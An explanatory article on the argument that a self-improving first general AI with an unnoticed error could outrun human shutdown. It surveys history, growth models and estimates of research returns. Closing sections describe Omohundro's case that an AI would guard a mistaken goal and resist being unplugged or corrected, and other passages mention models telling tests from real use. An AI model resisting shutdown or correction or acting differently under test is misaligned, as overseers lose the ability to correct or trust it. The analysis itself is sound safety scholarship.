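# Could an accidental runaway in the first general AI outpace human intervention? The argument and its evidence

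## The argument and its steps

The accidental runaway argument, from the field of AI safety, is that the first general AI could escape human control without anybody intending it. A general AI is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Such a system could do AI research and so help build its own successors. If it had a small error that its makers had missed, and each improvement made the next one come faster, the error could become dangerous before people noticed it and switched the system off.

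The argument does not require a machine that hates people or becomes conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces possible catastrophes to badly specified objectives, unexpected behaviour in new conditions and unsafe incentives, none of which requires malice. The argument can be written as a chain of five premises.

1. AI comes to do the work of improving AI. AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
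2. The loop amplifies its own gains. Each gain in research ability causes a larger further gain, which is a feedback runaway. If the process packs years of AI progress into months or less, it is an intelligence explosion.
3. The first such system contains an error its makers missed. It may be a bug, a badly chosen training signal or a misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its developers intended.
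4. The error survives and grows. Each system hands it on to the system it builds, and the consequences get larger as the systems get more capable.
5. People cannot stop it in time. They need time to notice a problem, trace it, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop. This time to unplug turns out longer than the time they have.

The conclusion is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It follows only if all five premises are true. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the rest. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance, which is still very high for an outcome of this kind.

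Refuting one premise would not show that AI is safe. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that general AI would threaten human survival even if premise 2 were false, because governments and universities might fail to keep up with a system that reached human level over months or even years. This weaker version of the argument still depends on an error and a slow response, but not on an intelligence explosion.

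### Turing, Wiener and Good

The off switch first appears in the literature in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk the British mathematician Alan Turing gave on BBC radio in May 1951. He imagined machines that think better than people do. He allowed that people might keep them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humanity would still feel greatly humbled. He did not explain how people would know when to turn off the power. In another text of that period, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he expected the machines to take control at some stage, since once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In a radio discussion in January 1952, he expressed a hope that resembles premise 2, that there would be a snowball effect in which the more a machine had learnt, the more easily it would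 learn other things.

The central problem for Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, was how people would know when to switch a machine off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that human control is itself a feedback process. People act, observe the effect and correct it, so the power to act is useless without timely information. He compared the lack of such information to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. When a machine handles data faster than people can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples involves a system with no intelligence, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output,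 whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also had evidence that makers lose track of what they have made, because checkers programs that learned could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. His argument requires only that a machine be faster than its operator and have a slightly wrong purpose, so it supports premises 3 and 5 without assuming any self-improvement.

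The idea of a self-improving machine came from the mathematician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), dates Good's first version to 1959, but the standard text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

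People who quote Good usually leave out that condition, as Gizmodo pointed out, along with the opening sentence of his paper, which called for building such a machine early because human survival depended on it. Yet his condition relies on the machine to tell us how to control it, and if premise 3 is true, that advice comes from a faulty machine.

His reasoning also leaves premise 2 open. The definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine can design a better one, but not that each round of design yields as much as the last. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with distinguishing self-improvement in the strong sense, which expands a system's capacity to improve, from just getting better at tasks. Growth models address the same question by setting the feedback against what *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*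 (2026) calls frontier hardness, the tendency of further improvements to get harder to find as capability advances. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, described the sceptics' broader complaint that once a danger holds "by definition", the premises may already assume the conclusion.

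### How a model learns, and where people still decide

This was theory for half a century, but by November 2026 AI companies were starting to pursue recursive self-improvement in earnest, as Conitzer (2026) describes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. A reader needs to know roughly how developers make AI models today to see where an error could enter and where people could catch it.

The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. In the initial training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next fragment, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Over many repetitions, the network learns to write, translate and program. Developers then refine it with further methods, together called post-training. The *International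 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, attributes a growing part of recent progress to these methods.

Reinforcement learning is a central post-training method. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, software that runs tests, or another AI model. Turing described the principle in his "heretical" text, in which a schoolmaster would teach the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A mechanic who suspected a fault could also return the machine to an earlier state. Developers can do the same today by restoring saved copies of the weights, but someone must first suspect a fault.

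The scoring is an obvious place for an error, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, whether or not the developers wanted it. Krakovna gives an old example from a related method, in which a program improves designs by trial and selection. Bird and Layzell used such a program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program came up with a makeshift radio that passed the test by picking up the signal of neighbouring computers.

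An agent is a model that software has connected to tools. It reads the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a program or editing a file, sees the result and chooses again, often for hours without a person approving each step. Because an agent can act on its own mistakes, people have less time to intervene than they do with a chatbot, whose output someone usually reads before it affects anything in the world.

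*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this change in the company's own work. Until 2023 its staff wrote their code themselves. They then began copying snippets from chatbots, later let agents write whole files, and now hand over hours of work to agents that delegate to other agents. People still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach is a dead end. They also review code, which has become a bottleneck because the agents produce more than people can check. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement only for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and wrote that it had not reached that point and might never do so.

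There is a wide middle ground between those two states. Conitzer asks whether a process still counts as self-improvement if AI does all the work and people only approve the proposed steps, and he doubts that the approval would mean much. Judges deciding on bail already tend to defer to an opaque "high-risk" label on a defendant, even though they know the field well. Reviewers would be in a worse position if a superhuman system argued to them that an even stronger one was safe. On this view, human approval at every stage would not refute premise 1 and could give false comfort about premise 5.

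### Four routes to harm

An accident, in the narrow sense, is a developer's mistake, such as a coding error or a wrong setting, that leads the system to do harm nobody intended. In learned misalignment, the code runs as written, but training has reinforced an aim the developers did not intend. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, and in deliberate design, someone builds the system to be harmful. Premise 3 covers accidents and learned misalignment, since in both cases the developers missed something. Misuse and deliberate design could also end in loss of control, but a criminal's success with an AI tool is not evidence that careful developers overlook errors.

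Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, instead sorted the routes to dangerous AI by cause and by whether the system became dangerous before or after its release. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists his causes as purpose, mistake, environment and the system's own development, including recursive self-improvement. An accidental runaway has two of these causes, because it starts as a mistake and then grows as the system improves itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also separates mistakes from misalignment, and it focuses its technical proposals on misalignment and misuse.

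Yampolskiy would dispute the emphasis on accident. He thought a spontaneous machine rebellion was probably the least likely path to danger. His follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), ranks deliberately malevolent AI as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, since a malicious builder can include every other sort of fault. The ranking covers how bad each route is, not how often it occurs. The case for worrying about accidents is that good intentions do not prevent them, so every developer runs the risk.

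Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow its developers' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think a method could in principle avoid this.

### Why the first system matters

Engineers learn much about safety from machines that failed. Wiener saw that this method does not work when a single failure does too much harm. He considered learning machines that might one day control a "push-button war" and observed that humanity would probably be wiped out before they had enough real experience to learn from. Designers would have to train them on war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

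The makers of the first general AI would face a similar difficulty. They could test it in artificial settings and study its weaker predecessors, but they would have no record of how such a system behaves when it is actually improving AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Conitzer writes that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the last two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. He argues that if people start a self-improving process and then step out of it, no further human input will correct the initial system if it is not aligned with humanity.

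The first general AI may also lack an equally capable AI monitor, a system that reads another AI's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks what looks wrong. The natural candidate is another general AI, and at the start there might be only one.

This part of the argument is weaker if progress is gradual. Anthropic's account of its own work describes a series of stages, with people at each stage having experience of the one before, while rival companies built similar systems. The first general AI might then be only slightly better than a dozen systems that people had already watched for months, some of which could serve as monitors. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far the first general AI is ahead of the best system its makers understand. A feedback runaway (premise 2) would widen that gap before rivals could catch up, and would also shorten the time available to unplug the AI.

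### Which evidence bears on which premise

Since no one has observed the whole chain, the evidence comes in pieces.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Findings that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI improves AI | Measurements of AI's share of research inside companies; expert forecasts | AI keeps failing at choosing problems and judging results |
| 2. Gains amplify | Growth models, with data on what each further improvement costs | Improvements get harder faster than AI speeds up the search; chips or electricity run short |
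| 3. A missed error | Faults that developers found only after release; experiments with small faults in training | Tests catch even faults that researchers hid on purpose |
| 4. The error grows | Experiments in which one model helps to train or select the next | Retraining and selection weed faults out |
| 5. Too little time | Accidents in older automated systems; incidents with agents; tests of shutdown and of AI monitors | People or automatic safeguards stop fast systems before serious harm |

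Premise 1 is the easiest to measure, but the measurements come largely from companies with an interest in the result. Evidence that AI speeds up research does not establish premise 2, because the gains may fade. Anthropic says progress could stall because of shortages of computing power or a lasting lack of research judgement, though it thinks this unlikely.

The kind of change matters for premise 4. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between revisions that disappear when a task ends, updates that persist, and changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. A fault in those procedures is the most worrying, since it can let later faults through. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignments in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. This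 is still a conjecture, since nobody has run the process to the end.

Premise 5 has the longest record of evidence, because people have operated machines faster than themselves for decades. However, older machines did not improve themselves, and neither did the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as part of a test. Such cases can show how long people take to notice and respond to a fast system, but not how much faster a self-improving one would move. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term oversight loss for the point at which supervisors can no longer reliably detect, constrain or reverse harmful behaviour, and warns that current methods of supervision weaken as capability grows. If that is right, people will respond to more capable systems no faster than they do in today's incidents.

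## When feedback in AI research amplifies itself

Good's argument left open whether each round of improvement would yield as much as the last. Physicists building the first nuclear reactor faced a similar question, and Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used that reactor to explain how self-improving AI might behave.

### Fermi's reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, while if it is above 1, each generation is larger and the reaction grows by itself.

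On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started up a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team had inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to keep k below 1. They drew one rod out six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered a further twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky (2013) recounts this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

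Fourteen doublings multiply a count about 16,000 times. Fermi could let this happen because k was only 1.0006 and about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fragments left by the split. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the pile could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, those released by the split itself, had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

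The multiplication factor, k, determines whether the reaction grows, and the time between generations strongly affects how long people have to push the rod back in. In AI research, k corresponds to the reproduction number, which measures how much further gain one gain in AI research ability produces. The time between generations corresponds to the development cycle, the time from an improvement in AI to the use of the improved AI in research.

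Yudkowsky stressed that he was not arguing by analogy, and he noted that uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal might work around an obstacle. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* also objects that self-improving AI differs in nature from a chain reaction. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to say in advance which pull of the rod would matter, and nobody has a theory of AI research that good.

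Yudkowsky also sketched what different values of k would mean for AI. With k well below 1, easy discoveries would run out, and millions of copies of a genius would achieve little more than one copy would. With k slightly above 1, AI systems would gradually speed up the world economy, and people would have some chance to react. With k far above 1 and no delay, an AI system could keep reinvesting its gains by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

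### From Bostrom's formula to the reproduction number

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first the effort comes from people, but once the system does much of the work itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence.

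Suppose that effort doubles whenever intelligence doubles. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence improves twice as fast after each doubling, which is exponential growth, like compound interest. If the difficulty doubles too, the two cancel out and intelligence rises at a constant speed. If the difficulty falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The formula gives no values for effort or difficulty, and it includes no delay, although the reactor shows how much a delay matters.

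*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds the delay and splits the formula into parts that companies could in principle measure. It measures AI capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks, on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps are equal percentage cuts in cost. On this scale, steady exponential progress is a straight line, and a feedback runaway curves upwards.

Suppose that AI becomes able to do its research tasks 1% more cheaply. If the whole benefit reached the next generation of AI, later research might become 3% more productive, which is a recursive gain of 3. In practice some of the benefit disappears on the way, because the AI's work fails its tests, waits for a human reviewer or never gets into the next model. If half of it arrives, productivity rises by only 1.5%. Meanwhile the same step has used up some of the easier discoveries, which makes further research,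 say, 2% less productive. The reproduction number, R, combines these effects:

R = share of gain transmitted × recursive gain ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Here R is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect fades. If the company improved its testing and review so that 80% of the benefit got through, R would be 1.2 and each gain would lead to a larger one, even though the AI was no more intelligent than before.

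The threshold therefore need not be reached when general AI arrives. A laboratory full of human researchers can pass on most of the gain if they test and adopt the AI's work efficiently, while a highly automated laboratory can lose most of it if the work is poor. A runaway might begin with systems well short of general AI, or general AI might arrive while R is still below 1, for instance because good ideas have become very hard to find.

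### Fast progress without a runaway, and a runaway without fast progress

More money, people or chips make research faster, but in the basic version of this model they do not change R. A laboratory that works twice as fast also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast. Steep improvement in AI is therefore not evidence of a runaway, since heavy spending could produce it with R below 1.

The speed of a runaway depends on R, on the pace of research and on the development cycle. The model follows a small extra gain, beyond what the trend would have brought:

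change in the gain = pace × (transmitted gain × size one cycle ago − hardening rate × size now)

Here "transmitted gain" is the recursive gain multiplied by the share that gets through. If the pace of research is very high, the two terms in the bracket must almost balance, because any difference between them would have an enormous effect. The gain now is then R times what it was one cycle ago. The growth rate approaches ln(R) divided by the cycle length, where ln is the natural logarithm. Extra research effort cannot raise this limit, which increases only with a larger R or a shorter cycle.

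| Reproduction number | Cycles for a gain to double | With a three-month cycle | With a one-week cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 22 months | 7 weeks |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 5 months | 12 days |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 days |

These are the shortest times possible. When research is slow, a runaway can take far longer to show. The illustrative starting values in *Recursive Criticality* are a baseline pace of 1/24 of the distance to the limits of current methods per year and a hardening rate of 2. With those values and R = 1.5, an extra gain would take about 17 years to double, and shortening the cycle from three months to one week would barely change that.

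A runaway could therefore begin unnoticed, because a gain that grows by 4% a year, as in this example, would be very hard to detect in noisy measurements of AI progress. As research sped up, the same R would produce faster and faster growth, until the development cycle set the limit. People who waited to see progress accelerate before intervening would be relying on a late signal. An earlier signal would be evidence that each improvement in AI's research ability was becoming more effective at producing the next. Measuring that requires data on several development cycles, most of which only the companies have.

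### How a runaway ends, and how it can spread across laboratories

If AI systems use up the possibilities of a given approach, R must eventually drop below 1, because research gets harder without limit while the recursive gain is bounded. The model's scenarios combine this effect with a transmitted share that rises as AI improves. In the weak runaway scenario, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 about a tenth of the way to the limit of current methods, peaks at roughly 1.06 and falls below 1 again about 30% of the way there.

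The scenarios place general AI halfway to that limit and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than general AI, 80% of the way. They assume a six-month cycle and a baseline in which general AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Years until general AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Feedback, R always below 1 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
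| Weak runaway | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the recursive gain and the positions of both thresholds are arbitrary. They show how much outcomes can differ under the same assumptions. The weak runaway ends well before general AI arrives, but the lead it creates persists and cuts the interval between general AI and superintelligence from 72 years to about 12. Feedback that never amplifies still shortens that interval by about 19 years. Only the strongest feedback leaves people less than half a year, the situation the accidental runaway argument usually describes.

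After one runaway ends, a new training method or type of AI model could open up more opportunities, make research easier and push R above 1 again. The feedback model allows several such runaways, each ending when its opportunities run out.

Laboratories also learn from one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same software. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further gain at home and 0.4 at its rival. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, so its internal records would show gains that fade. But each gain produces 1.1 further gains across the pair, so the pair is in a runaway. The model calculates this combined figure by putting the numbers in a matrix and taking its spectral radius, which measures how much the matrix amplifies repeated changes.

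In a scenario where three laboratories share many of their advances, superintelligence follows general AI in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that keep their advances to themselves. The sharing laboratories do this with 20% less effort. This makes premise 5, that people cannot stop the process in time, harder to reject. Switching off one company's systems might not stop a runaway that spans several companies.

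### Estimates of where AI research stands

Economists usually describe the same balance with the returns to research effort, written r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed the same. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their model, up to a constant, is:

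improvement in software per year = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, E grows in proportion to A, because halving the computing power each AI researcher needs doubles the number that the same chips can run. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, exceed 1.

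On the logarithmic scale used for the reproduction number, λ is the recursive gain and β is the rate at which research gets harder. So r is the reproduction number of a fully automated loop in which every gain feeds fully into further research.

Chan and colleagues use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied historical progress in three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today's after nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

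Because each doubling is shorter than the last, an infinite number of them would fit into about 19 months under this model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. The estimates of r are also uncertain. Their 90% intervals start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so for two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Rapid growth in the number of chips over the years studied probably pushes the estimates up, because some of the credit given to better software may belong to the chips. Leaving out most improvements made after the initial training may push them down.

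Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked instead at the loop as it works now, with people still doing part of the research. They asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. These are the return to research, the effect of better software on AI capability, and the effect of more capable AI on research.

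One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale, multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

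Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold rise is only about 9% per point, and meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold rise over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, so an average over the whole period may understate its present strength. The calculation also relies on engineers' ratings of their own productivity, which are weak evidence for such an important number.

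In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. On this view, no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a given number of chips does on those tasks. Neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks with almost no compute, but the project still waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour has to be spread across more tasks.

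An intelligence explosion from software alone requires both efficiency and capability to score above 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a score of 1.07. The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding growth from extra chips, the capability score is 3.45.

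Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. This is not a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates, and the model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments. The runs are more useful for showing what the outcome depends on. Efficiency was the lower score in 80% of them, and uncertainty about how fast it improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Existing estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten. Companies that run AI models could narrow this range, and outsiders would learn more from that than from another test of what AI can do.

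The estimates of Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues are compatible, because a loop that is too weak to amplify itself now could become strong enough once AI does nearly all the research. How much of the research AI already does is a separate empirical question. We cannot tell from these estimates whether something outside the simple models behind them would hold the loop back.

### Diminishing returns, scarce chips and long training runs

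Research gets harder in every field economists have studied closely. In agriculture and semiconductors, for example, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Believers in a runaway reply that the estimates of r already include this effect, and that AI differs from earlier technologies, such as better seeds, because each improvement supplies more researchers.

A harder version of the objection is that AI might improve some parts of the process quickly and others hardly at all. If half the cost of training a model comes from calculations that AI can make more efficient, eliminating that half only doubles overall efficiency. Some calculations also have a limit, since software that already uses its chips at 50% of their potential can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns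 to improve the part that holds it back. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson similarly argued that when tools improve one another, the bursts of progress usually run out quickly.

The dispute about chips is harder to resolve. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and millions of AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Experiments would then become a bottleneck unless careful thought could replace them. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the replacement is easy and below 1 if the scarcer input limits the result. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is above 1, software alone could produce an explosion, provided the returns to research were high enough. If it is below 1, software alone could do so only if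 ideas became easier to find as research advanced. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used far more computing power per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that the two replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models, because small experiments may reveal little about large systems. The largest models had grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment had risen faster than salaries. The same data then gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from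 zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thought cannot replace experiments at all.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, at every company and in every year. A later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and that experiments used the rest. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

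Those who expect a runaway can reply that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and that AI might learn to do this better. If experiments a thousandth of the size were equally informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But this supports their case only if AI keeps getting better at making these predictions, because in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed advantage from smaller experiments leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged.

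There is also evidence that software improvements need larger computers to have their full effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which methods for initial training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of leading models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, some of that progress would stop too.

The supply of computing power is currently growing quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* illustrates a shortage by supposing that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of general AI and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. Reaching that level would then take 18 years, but it would take about four at the roughly 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has estimated for recent years. AI companies can also spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips, but this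 loop is slower than one based on software alone because factories and power stations take years to build.

Data may also be a constraint, because public text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress beyond 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. In programming and mathematics, models can instead produce their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research works the same way, because a program can quickly check whether a change made training more efficient. Biology is different because its answers come from slow, expensive experiments. A runaway might therefore produce AI that is excellent at improving AI but much less impressive in other fields, which would still matter to people trying to supervise it.

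Long training runs are the nearest equivalent to Fermi's late neutrons. The largest can take three months or more, and a model cannot help with research until it is ready. In the mathematical model with a delay, the pace of progress can rise by at most a factor of R per development cycle. With the average r of about 1.4 from Chan and colleagues, a tenfold speed-up needs at least seven cycles, or 21 months if each cycle takes three months and 42 months if each takes six. Their own calculation, which includes no delay, gives 17 months.

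Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training instead of starting a new one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that AI self-improvement remains governable only because delays slow it enough for human institutions to act, and that these delays are eroding. If a company could update its research model every week, seven cycles would take less than two months, and the training run would no longer limit the pace.

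## Whether a small error would survive self-improvement

A runaway in AI research would produce very capable systems quickly, but those systems might do exactly what their makers hoped. The danger comes from premises 3 and 4, that the first general AI contains an error and that the error survives later rounds of improvement. Improving a machine usually means removing its faults, but whether self-improvement would remove this error depends on what kind of error it is.

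### Errors in code, in goals and in training

A coding error makes a program depart from its designers' plan. For example, a wrong sign in a scoring program could make training strengthen the behaviour it should discourage. Some coding errors are easy to notice. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours. If the setting had distorted the results but left the jobs running, people would have had much less reason to look for it.

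A system's code can work perfectly while its stated goal is wrong. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a chess robot that is told to maximize its own count of games won. The robot can do this without playing chess, by changing the number. The designers should have asked for won games instead of a high count.

Even if the code and the plan are both sound, an AI can learn the wrong lesson from training, because a set of examples usually fits more than one lesson. In a well-known story, possibly a legend, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted the researchers' photographs, including ones it had never seen, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the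 weather.

Yudkowsky shows in *Magical Categories* that training examples alone don't determine which concept a neural network learns. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms. A concept sorts every possible picture into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labelled example rules out half of the concepts that remain, so a million examples still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). The network's built-in bias toward some patterns determines which of these it learns, and that concept may differ from the one its makers had in mind.

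In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky divided such mistakes into technical failures, where the makers build something that does not work the way they think it does, and philosophical failures, where they build the wrong thing, so that even complete success would help nobody. Coding errors and wrong lessons from training are technical failures, while a badly chosen goal is usually a philosophical one, although Yudkowsky thought the distinction was not sharp.

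His example of a philosophical failure is a programmer who builds a favourite political system into an AI, believing that the system will make people happy. If the belief is false, the AI may well find out, just as an AI whose makers thought the Sun orbited the Earth could discover otherwise. But its instructions are to establish the system, so the discovery would not change what it does.

This difference is central to premise 4. More intelligence tends to correct false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions. It has no similar effect on a mistaken goal, because the system judges success by that goal.

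### Why a system might protect a mistaken goal

Omohundro argued that a capable system would also defend its goal against change. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal will judge changes to itself in the same way. The chess robot has a reason to adopt a better search method, because that would help it win more games from then on. A subtle change to its goal would make everything it did afterwards worse by the standard of its present goal, so it also has a reason to study its own design, state its goal precisely and guard it.

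*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that resists an engineer who wants it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It resists being unplugged for the same reason. This reasoning applies to any goal, including one that the makers got wrong. A system with a mistaken goal would therefore fix the bugs that slowed it down but resist having its goal corrected.

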